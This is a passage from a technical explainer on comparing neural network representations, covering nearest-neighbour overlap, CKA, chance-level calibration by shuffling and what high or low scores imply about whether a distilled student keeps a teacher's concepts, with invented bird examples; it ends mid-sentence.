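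A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs using n − 1 edges with the smallest possible total length. One can build it by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and adding an edge whenever it joins two groups not yet connected. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of edges common to both networks' trees as a global counterpart to mutual kNN, because a tree must also connect distant clusters.

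Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question how global this score is in practice. Every minimum spanning tree contains the edge from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these edges made up about 88 per cent of the shared edges, so the score mostly reflected the overlap at k = 1. The two scores can still differ. For example, with the same rule for ties, the trees of both bird networks connect A to B, A to C and B to D, which gives a tree overlap of 1.

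### Why rotation leaves the neighbours unchanged

Researchers usually choose neighbours by Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or inner product. All three depend only on the Gram matrix, which rotation does not change. The neighbour rankings therefore stay the same, and so do the neighbour lists and the number of shared neighbours. The same argument applies to Y with its own rotation R. It also covers Jaccard similarity, rank similarity and spanning-tree overlap, which use the same distances. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) proves the result for separate rotations of an image model and a text model, with a fixed rule for ties.

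All three criteria ignore rotation, but they can select different neighbours. The table shows the nearest neighbour of each bird in the two-unit network.

| Bird | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | B | B or D |
| B | A | A | D |
| C | A | D | D |
| D | B | C | B |

D is nearest, or tied for nearest, to every other bird by inner product because it has the longest activation vector. Scaling every row to unit length first makes the three criteria agree, since the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine.

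### Where the invariance breaks

Not every distance gives a rotation-invariant score. City-block distance, for example, adds up the absolute differences along each axis. By this measure, the point (3, 0) is 3 units from (0, 0), and (2, 2) is 4 units away. A 45-degree rotation about (0, 0) moves these points to (2.12, 2.12) and (0, 2.83), which are 4.24 and 2.83 units away, so the second point becomes the nearer one.

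| Point | Euclidean, before and after | City-block, before | City-block, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.83 |

The point (2, 2) is nearer by Euclidean distance both before and after the rotation, but by city-block distance (3, 0) is nearer before the rotation and (2, 2) is nearer afterwards. Rotation can also change the neighbours found using Pearson correlation across units, for the same reason that the original form of RSA is sensitive to rotation.

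Preprocessing can break the invariance even when rotation doesn't change the distance. Some units in transformers have extremely large activations, so Huh and colleagues truncate individual entries above the 95th percentile. Truncation depends on the axes. With a limit of 3.5, the vector (3, 4) becomes (3, 3.5), but the same vector rotated to (5, 0) becomes (3.5, 0). The resulting score is therefore not exactly rotation-invariant, although the overlap formula is. A researcher can measure how much this matters by applying random rotations before truncation and recomputing the score.

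Approximate search is another possible source of error. Finding exact neighbours among millions of inputs is slow, so many programs use an index that checks only some of the candidates. For instance, a k-d tree divides the space with cuts at right angles to the coordinate axes. An exact search of the tree still finds the true neighbours, but a search that stops early may miss some, and rotation can change which ones it misses. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Back into Plato's Cave* by using exact search, even with 15 million inputs.

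Ties can also cause small changes. Bird A is exactly as far from B as from C, but rounding errors after a rotation may make one appear slightly closer. The tie-breaking rule then no longer applies, so A's list of nearest neighbours can change.

### Other changes that leave the score the same

Besides rotation, the choice of distance determines which changes to one network's activations the score ignores.

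| Change to one network | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | same | same | same |
| Scaling the whole layer | same | same | same |
| Translation | same | can change | can change |
| Rescaling each input separately | can change | same | can change |
| Stretching some directions more than others | can change | can change | can change |

Adding 10 to unit 1 for every bird is a translation, and it changes C's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity from D to A. Centring the activations is also a translation, so researchers who use cosine similarity should report whether they centred first.

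Multiplying each input's row by its own positive number changes the rows' lengths but not the angles between them. RMSNorm without its learned gains rescales rows in this way, so it does not change their cosine neighbours.

Stretching changes the neighbours under all three criteria. Multiplying the crest unit of the two-unit bird network by ten makes C and D each other's nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. At k = 1, the overlap between the original and stretched networks is 0.5.

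The score also doesn't change under any distortion that preserves the order of distances from each input. Suppose a layer has one unit, with activations of 0, 1, 3 and 7 on four inputs. Changing the last activation from 7 to 100 leaves every neighbour ranking the same, so the overlap by Euclidean distance is 1 for every k, but linear CKA between the two versions is 0.86.

### What a perfect overlap implies

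Two sets of activations can have perfect nearest-neighbour overlap without being rotations of each other, even after allowing for scale and translation. Shi and colleagues order several kinds of agreement by strength, and the table below includes four of them. If no two distances are equal, agreement in any row implies agreement in all the rows beneath it.

| What the two networks share | Score that equals 1 |
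|---|---|
| All distances, up to a common factor | Linear CKA |
| The order of all distances between pairs | RSA with Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation |
| The order of distances from each input | Euclidean overlap at every k |
| The set of each input's k nearest neighbours | Euclidean overlap at that k |

A CKA of 1 therefore implies a Euclidean overlap of 1 at every k. It implies the same for cosine neighbours only if both matrices are centred before the neighbours are found, because translation doesn't affect CKA but can change which neighbours are closest by cosine similarity.

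*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proves that the overlap is 1 at every k from 1 to n − 2 exactly when both representations rank the other inputs by distance in the same order from every input. It also cites a result that, under suitable conditions, the order of distances determines the activations up to rotation, translation and uniform scaling as the number of inputs grows without limit. An overlap of 1 at every k on many inputs can therefore guarantee almost as much as a CKA of 1.

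A perfect overlap at a single k is much weaker evidence of similarity. Suppose a teacher's only unit has activations of −3, 0, 1 and 100 on four inputs, and a student's has −100, 0, 1 and 4. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1. Linear CKA is only 0.16, because the outlier is the fourth input in the teacher but the first in the student.

If the overlap at k is perfect, a classifier that labels each input by a majority vote among its k nearest neighbours is guaranteed to make the same predictions on the evaluation inputs in both models, whatever the concept, because the neighbours are the same. Perfect overlap does not guarantee this for linear probes, as four more invented birds show.

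| Bird | Crest | Teacher's activations | Student's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | red | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| F | red | (1, 10) | (0, 10) |
| G | blue | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| H | blue | (0, 10) | (1, 10) |

In both models, E and G are each other's nearest neighbours, as are F and H, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1. A probe on the teacher's first unit classifies crest colour perfectly. No linear probe can do this in the student, because the line between the two red-crested birds crosses the line between the two blue-crested ones. The nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong about all four birds in both models, since each bird's nearest neighbour has the other crest colour. Overlap can therefore be perfect even when the student has lost a concept that the teacher encodes linearly.

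### The effect of k

If k equals n − 1, each list contains every other input, so the overlap is always 1. For smaller k, the score tests finer distinctions as the ratio of k to n falls. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of 1,000 inputs, but the nearest 0.001 per cent of a million.

Koepke and colleagues measured this effect with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. They took 1,024 captioned images and searched for each one's neighbours in collections of different sizes.

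| Collection searched | Overlap at k = 1 | Overlap at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 image–caption pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million image–caption pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The overlap stayed stable when k was always 1 per cent of the collection, and also at fixed k when both models were of the same type. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the image and language models share only coarse structure. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour in both models might be the only other car available. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the change of scale, because a larger collection with the same k compares the models over shorter distances.

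Neighbour lists also change more easily in larger collections. Suppose the student's distances from an input differ from the teacher's by at most δ. The input's list is certain to keep the same members if the gap between the teacher's kth and (k+1)th distances is larger than 2δ, since the neighbours move away by at most δ and the other inputs move closer by at most δ. These gaps shrink as more inputs fill the space, so smaller differences between the models can change the lists.

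It is therefore useful to report n and the scores at several values of k when comparing a teacher and student. In the example with birds E to H, the overlap falls from 1 at k = 1 to 0.5 at k = 2 because the teacher's second neighbour has the same crest colour and the student's does not. Soares and colleagues avoid choosing k by measuring how often the two models agree on which of two inputs is closer to a third. Rotation doesn't change this score either, and if there are no ties, it equals 1 exactly when the overlap is 1 at every k.

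### What a local measure can detect

Linear CKA uses every pair of inputs, and pairs with large centred inner products influence the score most. Huh and colleagues chose mutual kNN partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Mutual kNN with a small k leaves such pairs out.

Nearest-neighbour overlap can also detect changes that barely affect CKA. For birds E to H, the overlap at k = 2 shows a difference between teacher and student, although their linear CKA is 0.9999 because the second unit accounts for almost all the variance and is identical in both models.

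Chan and colleagues found a similar contrast in real language models, which they compared before and after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. The training largely preserved the models' global geometry, as measured by linear CKA, but rearranged their local neighbourhoods, as measured by Jaccard similarity.

The rearrangement had little visible effect on later performance. Chan and colleagues trained the original and reinforcement-trained models further, in the same way, to produce text embeddings, vectors used for tasks such as search. Across four pairs of models and three sets of benchmarks, the average scores within a pair differed by less than 0.7 points. A low overlap can therefore indicate a real difference between models, but it doesn't show that the difference matters for a particular use.

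As You and colleagues point out, CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, while mutual kNN is local and uses only the identities of neighbours. To separate these differences, they gave each shared neighbour a weight of exp(−|log d − log d′|/τ), where d and d′ are its distances in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. With τ = 1, a neighbour twice as far away in one model as in the other counts half. With τ = 0.01, a difference of 1 per cent reduces the weight to 0.37. Across the vision and language models they tested, agreement weakened as τ became smaller, both for neighbour lists and for spanning trees. The models were therefore more alike in which inputs were related than in how far apart those inputs were.

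Measures can disagree even when they ignore the same transformations. In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) compared 11 language models of about seven billion parameters using four measures invariant to rotation and uniform scaling, including Jaccard similarity and Procrustes distance. On a set of commonsense reasoning questions, the average rank correlation between the measures' scores for pairs of models was only 0.35. One model, Falcon, stood out from the others by Jaccard similarity and Procrustes distance, but much less by the other two measures.

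## How much similarity arises by chance

Two networks can get a high similarity score even when their representations are independent, meaning that the first network's activations on an input carry no information about the second network's activations on that input. Linear CKA can be as high as 0.8 in this case, although one might expect a score near 0. A score for a teacher and a student therefore means little until one knows what two independent representations would score with the same layer widths and number of inputs.

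### The chance level of CKA

The numerator of linear CKA is a sum of squared inner products between the two networks' units. Dividing each inner product by n − 1 turns it into a covariance, and the sum of the squared covariances is the cross-covariance energy. Suppose that each network's units are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that the two networks are independent. The true covariance between a unit of one network and a unit of the other is then 0. An estimate from n inputs misses 0 by a small amount, whose average square is 1/(n−1). Squares are never negative, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that the expected energy is

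d_x d_y/(n−1),

where d_x and d_y are the widths of the two layers. With 4,096 units in each layer and 1,024 inputs, a typical estimated covariance is only about 0.03. But there are almost 17 million pairs of units, so the energy is about 16,400.

CKA divides this energy by the Frobenius norms of the two networks' own covariance matrices. For Gaussian activations and a layer of width d, the expected square of that norm is d(n+d)/(n−1). If both layers have width d, the chance level is therefore approximately

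CKA ≈ [d^2/(n−1)] / [d(n+d)/(n−1)] = d/(n+d).

The chance level in the example is 4,096/5,120 = 0.80. If the two layers have different widths, the chance level is the geometric mean of their values, so a teacher with 4,096 units and an unrelated student with 1,024 would score about √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. Lowering the chance level to 0.05 for two layers of 4,096 units would take about 78,000 inputs.

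This happens because independent random vectors with thousands of entries have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another. Each network's Gram matrix therefore has large, almost equal entries on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere, so two such matrices look alike whatever the networks represent.

Width also inflates the scores of related networks. Gröger and colleagues consider two networks that share a fraction ρ of their variance, for which CKA with unlimited inputs would be ρ^2. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider. Extending the calculation above to this case gives about (nρ^2 + d)/(n + d). If the networks share half their variance, the true CKA is 0.25, but with 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs the measured value is about 0.85, only 0.05 more than two unrelated networks would score.

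Real layers don't spread their variance evenly over all directions, so their width alone does not determine the chance level. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly shuffling one network's inputs:

√(PR_X · PR_Y)/(n−1), where PR = (tr K)^2/||K||_F^2

and K is the centred Gram matrix. PR, the participation ratio, measures a layer's effective dimension. It equals p if the variance is spread evenly over p directions, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates. Two layers with an effective dimension of 20 have a chance level of only 0.02 on 1,024 inputs, however many units they have.

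### The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap

The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n−1) at any width, because each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has that probability of also being among its k nearest in an unrelated network. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is about 0.01, compared with 0.80 for CKA in the example above.

Random variation around this level is also small. Gröger and colleagues derive the variance of the number of shared neighbours for a single input. If the counts for different inputs were independent, which is only approximately true, the overlap would have a standard deviation of about 0.001. An overlap of 0.02 would then be far outside the range expected by chance.

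They also measured how other scores behave on independent random activations as the width d grows.

| Measure | Score for independent activations |
|---|---|
| Linear and Gaussian CKA | rises with d/n |
| Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity | rises with d/n |
| CCA, mean correlation | highest when d is close to n, then falls |
| PWCCA | approaches its maximum once d reaches n |
| SVCCA | changes little with width |
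| RSA | stays near 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | k/(n−1) at any width |

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Choosing the highest inflates the score a second time. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above their average. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

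Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum score over M layer pairs exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ bounds the spread of the individual scores. This holds even if the scores are correlated, as those of neighbouring layers usually are. The excess grows slowly with M, but it tends to raise the maximum score for deeper models, which have more layers to compare and are often wider as well. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, the highest CKA rose as the number of layers per model grew from 2 to 128.

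### Correcting a score by shuffling

Both kinds of inflation can be estimated by shuffling the inputs of one network. If row 1 of the teacher's matrix belongs to bird A, row 1 of the shuffled student's matrix might belong to bird C. Shuffling keeps the geometry of each network intact but destroys the correspondence between them. The procedure of Gröger and colleagues is as follows:

1. Compute the score to be reported on the correctly paired inputs. If this is the highest score over all pairs of layers, include the search.
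2. Shuffle the rows of one network's activation matrices, using the same order for all its layers.
3. Repeat the whole computation, including the search for the best pair of layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new random order each time.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the original, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This gives the p-value.
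6. Sort the original and shuffled scores together from lowest to highest, and take the one 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
7. Compute the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score. If the result is negative, replace it with 0.

Calibration leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged and sets any score at or below the threshold τ to 0. In the example where two networks share half their variance, the raw score s is 0.85 and τ is about 0.80, so the calibrated score is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which is the true value.

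Step 3 is essential when the reported score comes from a search. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still gave inflated scores in the simulation.

The four-bird example shows why a high score on few inputs is weak evidence of similarity. The two-unit network and the network that copies its unit 2 have a CKA of 0.94. Over all 24 possible orders of the birds, the average CKA is 0.42, and two orders, including the original, reach 0.94. The exact p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.08, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

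Calibration preserves rotation invariance because shuffling the inputs only reorders the rows and columns of a Gram matrix. Calibrating CKA also takes little compute, since one can reorder the same matrix for every shuffle. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles added about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

The p-value is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable when the networks are unrelated. Words from the same document, for example, tend to have related activations in any language model. Shuffling words individually destroys this structure and could make the chance level look too low. A researcher can instead shuffle whole documents of equal length, or shuffle only within groups of related inputs.

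### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA corrects the effect of width without shuffling. It replaces HSIC, the quantity in CKA's numerator and denominator, with an unbiased estimate that Song and colleagues published in 2012. The estimate first sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to 0, which removes the large entries that make unrelated networks look alike. For the resulting matrices K and L, it is

[tr(KL) + S(K)S(L)/((n−1)(n−2)) − 2S(KL)/(n−2)] / (n(n−3)),

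where S(·) is the sum of all entries of a matrix. The second and third terms do the work of centring.

Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over random shuffles, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n−3))), or about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Individual scores can therefore be slightly negative. Gröger and colleagues found that debiased and calibrated CKA agreed closely for single pairs of layers. But debiasing does not correct for searching over layers, because the highest of many scores centred on 0 is usually above 0.

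### The dispute over converging representations

These corrections have changed a debate about whether neural networks are becoming more alike. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. As evidence, they found that more capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with image models on a set of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia.

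Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability ranking.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

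After calibration, the global measures largely stopped rising with model capability, while neighbourhood agreement continued to rise. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

In April 2026, Koepke and colleagues questioned how local this agreement is, since two models can share ten neighbours out of 1,024 by agreeing only on broad categories. In a collection of a million captioned images, the overlap between ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) was much lower and no longer increased with the language models' capability. The trend returned when they set k to 1 per cent of the larger collection. Chance does not explain the fall, since subtracting the overlap expected by chance changes the scores by at most 0.009. Short captions do not explain it either,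 because the overlap also fell with captions of about 500 words.

You et al. objected in September 2026 that comparing CKA with nearest-neighbour overlap changes both the scale of the comparison and whether distances have to agree. They found that spanning-tree overlap, which they regard as global, also kept its trend with model size after calibration. They then gave less weight to shared neighbours and tree edges whose lengths differed between the models. At a tolerance of τ = 0.1, the calibrated scores fell to 39 per cent of their original value for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. At τ = 0.01, both fell to about 6 per cent. The trend with model size also weakened, which is more informative because a stricter tolerance necessarily lowers the scores. On this view, convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but only weakly to distances.

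Shi and colleagues showed in October 2026 that most of the shared tree edges in these models connect nearest neighbours, so the evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks. They also found that calibrating the highest score over all layers can remove a trend in CKA even if the models are becoming more similar, which is a problem for the evidence against global agreement.

Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, while another has a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.40. The highest score, 0.50, comes from the first pair, but the highest shuffled score usually comes from the second and is about 0.40. The calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.17, although the first pair alone would score (0.50 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.44. If larger models have layers with a higher effective dimension, the threshold can rise faster than the score. Overlap avoids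 this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

Shi and colleagues tested the effect in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and highest CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
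| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibrating CKA at a fixed layer instead, either halfway through the network or at the end, did not change the trend's sign in any of the four families. This leaves global convergence possible but is not strong evidence for it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Preprocessing also mattered, since leaving out the truncation of extreme activations reversed the trends in both CKA and overlap in the middle layers of BLOOMZ.

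The papers also disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01, whereas Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend with model size by at most 0.06 in any family. One would expect the smaller change from a measure whose chance level is already 0, but the two papers grouped the models differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

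What has survived every correction is agreement between image and language models on coarse neighbourhoods. Whether their overall geometry is also converging remains open.

### Why shuffled inputs are a weak comparison for distillation

A calibrated score above 0 is evidence that two networks are related in some way, but such a score is easy to get. All 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model scored above 0 on both CKA and overlap. A teacher and student usually process the same kind of input and learn from similar data, so they would almost certainly score above 0 even if distillation had contributed nothing.

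Comparing a score with those of other related models is more informative than comparing it with chance, since a score can be far above chance but well below the scores of related models. Koepke and colleagues found an overlap of 0.058 at k = 1 between a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. This is almost 60 times the chance level of 0.001, but only about a tenth of the overlap between two language models of different sizes from the same family, which was around 0.6.

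The useful comparison for a distilled student is another student trained the same way but without this teacher. Suppose a distilled student has a debiased CKA of 0.90 with the teacher, and shuffling gives scores near 0. If the comparison student scores 0.88, the teacher's influence could account for at most 0.02 of the similarity, and even that difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

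## Why an overall score rarely settles the case of one concept

A similarity score describes a whole layer, and crest colour is one of many properties a layer can encode. Linear CKA is an average over random labellings of the evaluation inputs, and a concept is one such labelling, so one can calculate how much a single concept contributes to the score. A student can score above 0.99 even if it has lost a concept completely, and it can score 0.20 even if it has kept every concept.

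### CKA as an average over labelling tasks

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start from a single task. Let z be a list of n target values, one for each evaluation input, such as +1 for every red-crested bird and −1 for every blue-crested one. A linear readout multiplies the centred activations X by a list of weights w. The best weights are those that maximise

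(1/n) z^T X w − (b/2) w^T w.

The first term is larger when the readout agrees with the labels, and the second penalizes large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = X^T z/(bn). The readout Xw is therefore XX^T z/(bn), the Gram matrix multiplied by the labels and divided by bn.

Let K and L be the centred Gram matrices of the teacher and student, each scaled to Frobenius norm 1. The two readouts are Kz and Lz, up to a constant. Their inner product, z^T K L z, measures how well they agree on this task.

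Now suppose a coin toss decides each input's label, +1 or −1. The product of two different inputs' labels averages 0, and the square of any label is 1. Only the diagonal entries of KL contribute to the average, so the average agreement is tr(KL). This is the linear CKA of the two models, since K and L both have norm 1.

Other costs on the readout lead to other measures.

| What the cost applies to | Resulting measure |
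|---|---|
| The weights | Linear CKA |
| The readout's output | Mean squared canonical correlation (layers of equal width) |
| Both, as in ridge regression | GULP distance |

Harvey and colleagues show that, on a finite set of inputs, the squared distance in *GULP* (2022) equals the squared difference between the two readouts, averaged over labellings. The score a researcher computes is therefore again an average, even though *GULP* defines the distance by the worst-case gap in performance over all regularised regression tasks, which sounds like a guarantee for single concepts.

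Harvey and colleagues also consider the best and worst cases, which are the highest and lowest values of z^T K L z over all labellings z of length 1. These are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2. The worst case is of limited use because it is never above 0, even for a student that copies the teacher perfectly. This is because centring makes both readouts zero when every input has the same label. A useful worst case would have to cover only labellings that the teacher encodes.

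They suggest using z^T K L z with a fixed z to test a specific hypothesis. This tests inheritance much more directly than the average does, but the penalty on the weights can still make the result misleading, as a small example shows.

### A concept lost at a score of 0.99999

Six more invented birds differ in body size and crest colour. The teacher's unit 1 roughly tracks body size, and its unit 2 encodes crest colour. The student has only a copy of unit 1.

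| Bird | Crest | Teacher, unit 1 | Teacher, unit 2 | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| J | blue | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| K | red | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| L | blue | 10.2 | −0.5 | 10.2 |
| M | red | 20 | 0.5 | 20 |
| N | blue | 20.2 | −0.5 | 20.2 |

In both models, I and J are each other's nearest neighbours, as are K and L, and M and N, so nearest-neighbour overlap at k = 1 is 1. After centring, the sum of squares is 400.06 for unit 1 and 1.5 for unit 2, and the inner product of the two units is −0.3. These values give a linear CKA of 0.99999.

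A probe on the teacher's unit 2 classifies crest colour perfectly. In the student, the colours alternate along a single line, so the best linear probe gets four of the six birds right, where guessing would get three on average. With 100 such pairs of birds, the best linear probe would get 101 out of 200. The student has lost the direction that carried crest colour in the teacher, although it still gives the two birds in each pair slightly different values, so a flexible nonlinear classifier could tell them apart.

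The score for this one labelling, the cosine between the two readouts Kz and Lz, is 0.96, so it does not show the loss either. Crest colour is very slightly correlated with body size in these six birds, and body size has so much more variance that it dominates the readout even in the teacher, where a perfect probe for crest colour exists. If the penalty is on the readout's output instead, as it is for CCA, the same cosine is 0.01. A researcher testing one concept therefore has to choose both the labels and a readout that recovers the concept from the teacher.

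Low variance is not the only way for a loss to go unnoticed. Suppose the teacher's layer has 101 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, each carrying a different concept, and the student keeps 100 of them unchanged. K then has 101 eigenvalues of 1/√101 and L has 100 eigenvalues of 1/√100, so

CKA = 100/(√101 × √100) = 0.995.

The readouts agree perfectly for 100 concepts, but the student's readout is zero for the missing one. Even if the student lost ten of the 101 concepts, CKA would still be 0.95.

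### The guarantee that a high score does give

CKA does limit how much a single concept can change. The limit derived below follows from the definitions and is not a theorem of Harvey and colleagues.

Let z be the centred labels of a concept, scaled to length 1. The strength of the concept is z^T K z in the teacher and z^T L z in the student. It is 0 when no unit correlates with the labels, and it can reach 1 only when the whole layer varies along a single direction that matches them. Because K and L both have Frobenius norm 1,

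||K − L||_F^2 = 1 + 1 − 2 tr(KL) = 2(1 − CKA).

The difference between the two strengths is z^T (K − L) z. This is the sum of the entries of K − L, each multiplied by the matching entry of zz^T, a matrix whose norm is also 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such a sum cannot exceed the product of the two norms. For every concept, therefore,

|z^T K z − z^T L z| ≤ √(2(1 − CKA)).

At a CKA of 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.14. A concept with a strength of 0.20 in the teacher must then have a strength of at least 0.06 in the student, but a concept with a strength of 0.10 in the teacher may be absent from the student.

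Both the case of 101 directions and the example with six birds come very close to this bound. In the first, the lost concept had a strength of 1/√101, or 0.0995, and the bound at that CKA is 0.0996. In the second, crest colour has a strength of 0.0039 in the teacher and 0.00015 in the student, and the difference equals the bound to three significant figures.

Strengths are easier to interpret as shares of variance. If a concept's labels match one direction exactly, and that direction accounts for a share s of the layer's variance, the concept has a strength of s√PR, where PR is the layer's effective dimension (the participation ratio). The table shows how large s must be in the teacher for the bound to guarantee that the student has any trace of the concept.

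| CKA | Largest possible change in strength | Share of variance needed, PR = 20 | Share of variance needed, PR = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 1.0% | 0.45% |
| 0.9999 | 0.014 | 0.32% | 0.14% |

These requirements are hard to meet. In a layer with 20 directions of equal variance, no concept can have a strength above 1/√20, or 0.22, so a CKA below 0.975 guarantees nothing about any concept. For a concept that carries a thousandth of the variance in a layer with an effective dimension of 20, CKA would have to exceed 0.99999 to guarantee anything about it.

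The bound applies only to the ordinary CKA score, and only on the evaluation inputs. It cannot be applied to a debiased or calibrated score, because its derivation relies on the norms of the full Gram matrices.

### Why a trace is not yet a concept

A strength above zero means that at least one unit in the student correlates with the labels, but the concept may still be hard to read from the student's activations. Let R^2 be the share of the labels' variance that a linear regression on those activations explains. The largest eigenvalue of L is at most 1, and the strength is at most R^2 times that eigenvalue, so R^2 is at least as large as the strength.

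A strength of 0.06 therefore guarantees an R^2 of only 0.06, or a correlation of about 0.24 between the labels and the best linear prediction. A yes-or-no prediction with that correlation would be right about 62 per cent of the time on a balanced concept. The real probe may do much better, but we can't infer that from the score.

A probe can also work well on a concept with low strength. Crest colour has a strength of only 0.0039 in the teacher of the six-bird example, yet a probe reads it without error. Strength depends on both how well the activations match the labels and how much variance they carry, while a probe needs only the match.

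A random labelling also has some strength by chance, on average √PR/(n − 1), which is 0.0045 for n = 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension (PR) of 20. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a regression probe can usually fit any labelling of those inputs perfectly, so only its accuracy on new inputs is informative.

A trace also doesn't show whether the student uses the concept. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) compares vision-language models before and after unlearning, which here means training a model to stop complying with harmful requests. For the model LLaVA, unlearning on text alone cut the success rate of harmful visual requests from 86 to 1 per cent, even though the old and new visual representations were similar, with a CKA of 0.95. In the other five of the six combinations of model and experiment, a lower CKA went with a larger effect on behaviour,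 but the LLaVA exception means that behaviour can't be inferred from the score alone.

An overall score is even less able to show where the concept came from, because the bound is symmetric in teacher and student and holds equally for two models trained independently of each other.

Nearest-neighbour overlap at a fixed k gives no comparable bound. In the next example, each row represents two birds whose activations are 0.1 apart, with the value shown as their midpoint.

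| Pair of birds | Crest | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | red | −9 | 10 |
| 3 | blue | 9 | −9 |
| 4 | blue | 10 | 9 |

Every bird's nearest neighbour is the other member of its pair in both models, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1. Crest colour has a strength of 0.997 in the teacher and exactly 0 in the student, where both colours have the same average activation. The overlap can therefore be 1 even when a concept's strength falls by almost the largest possible amount. CKA, however, falls to 0.003. A nearest-neighbour classifier would still identify crest colour in the student, so the student has lost only the linear form of the concept.

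### Low scores when nothing is missing

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low score that a student has lost something. Take a teacher with 100 uncorrelated directions of equal variance and a student that is identical except that one direction is ten times as long. The stretched direction has 100 times its former variance, and

CKA = (100 + 99)/(√100 × √(100^2 + 99)) = 199/1,005 = 0.20.

The stretch is invertible, so the student has lost no linear information, and CCA between teacher and student is 1. But each of the other 99 concepts falls in strength from 0.10 to 0.01, because the stretched direction now accounts for about half the variance and nearly all of the Gram matrix's norm.

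Redundant units have the same effect. One hundred copies of a unit add as much to the Gram matrix as a single unit with activations ten times as large. Yamins and Nayebi point out that two networks can therefore have the same functional units and very different CKA or RSA scores, only because one has more copies of some units. In their account, each network's similarity table is the sum of a task-dependent core and a residue from duplicated and rescaled units, and the residue can dominate the raw score.

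A few inputs can lower the score just as much as one direction can. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a set of activations, moved some of the points a distance c in one direction, and calculated the CKA between the original and the copy as c grows without limit. If a fraction ρ of the points stays in place and their average position is m, measured from the overall centre, CKA approaches

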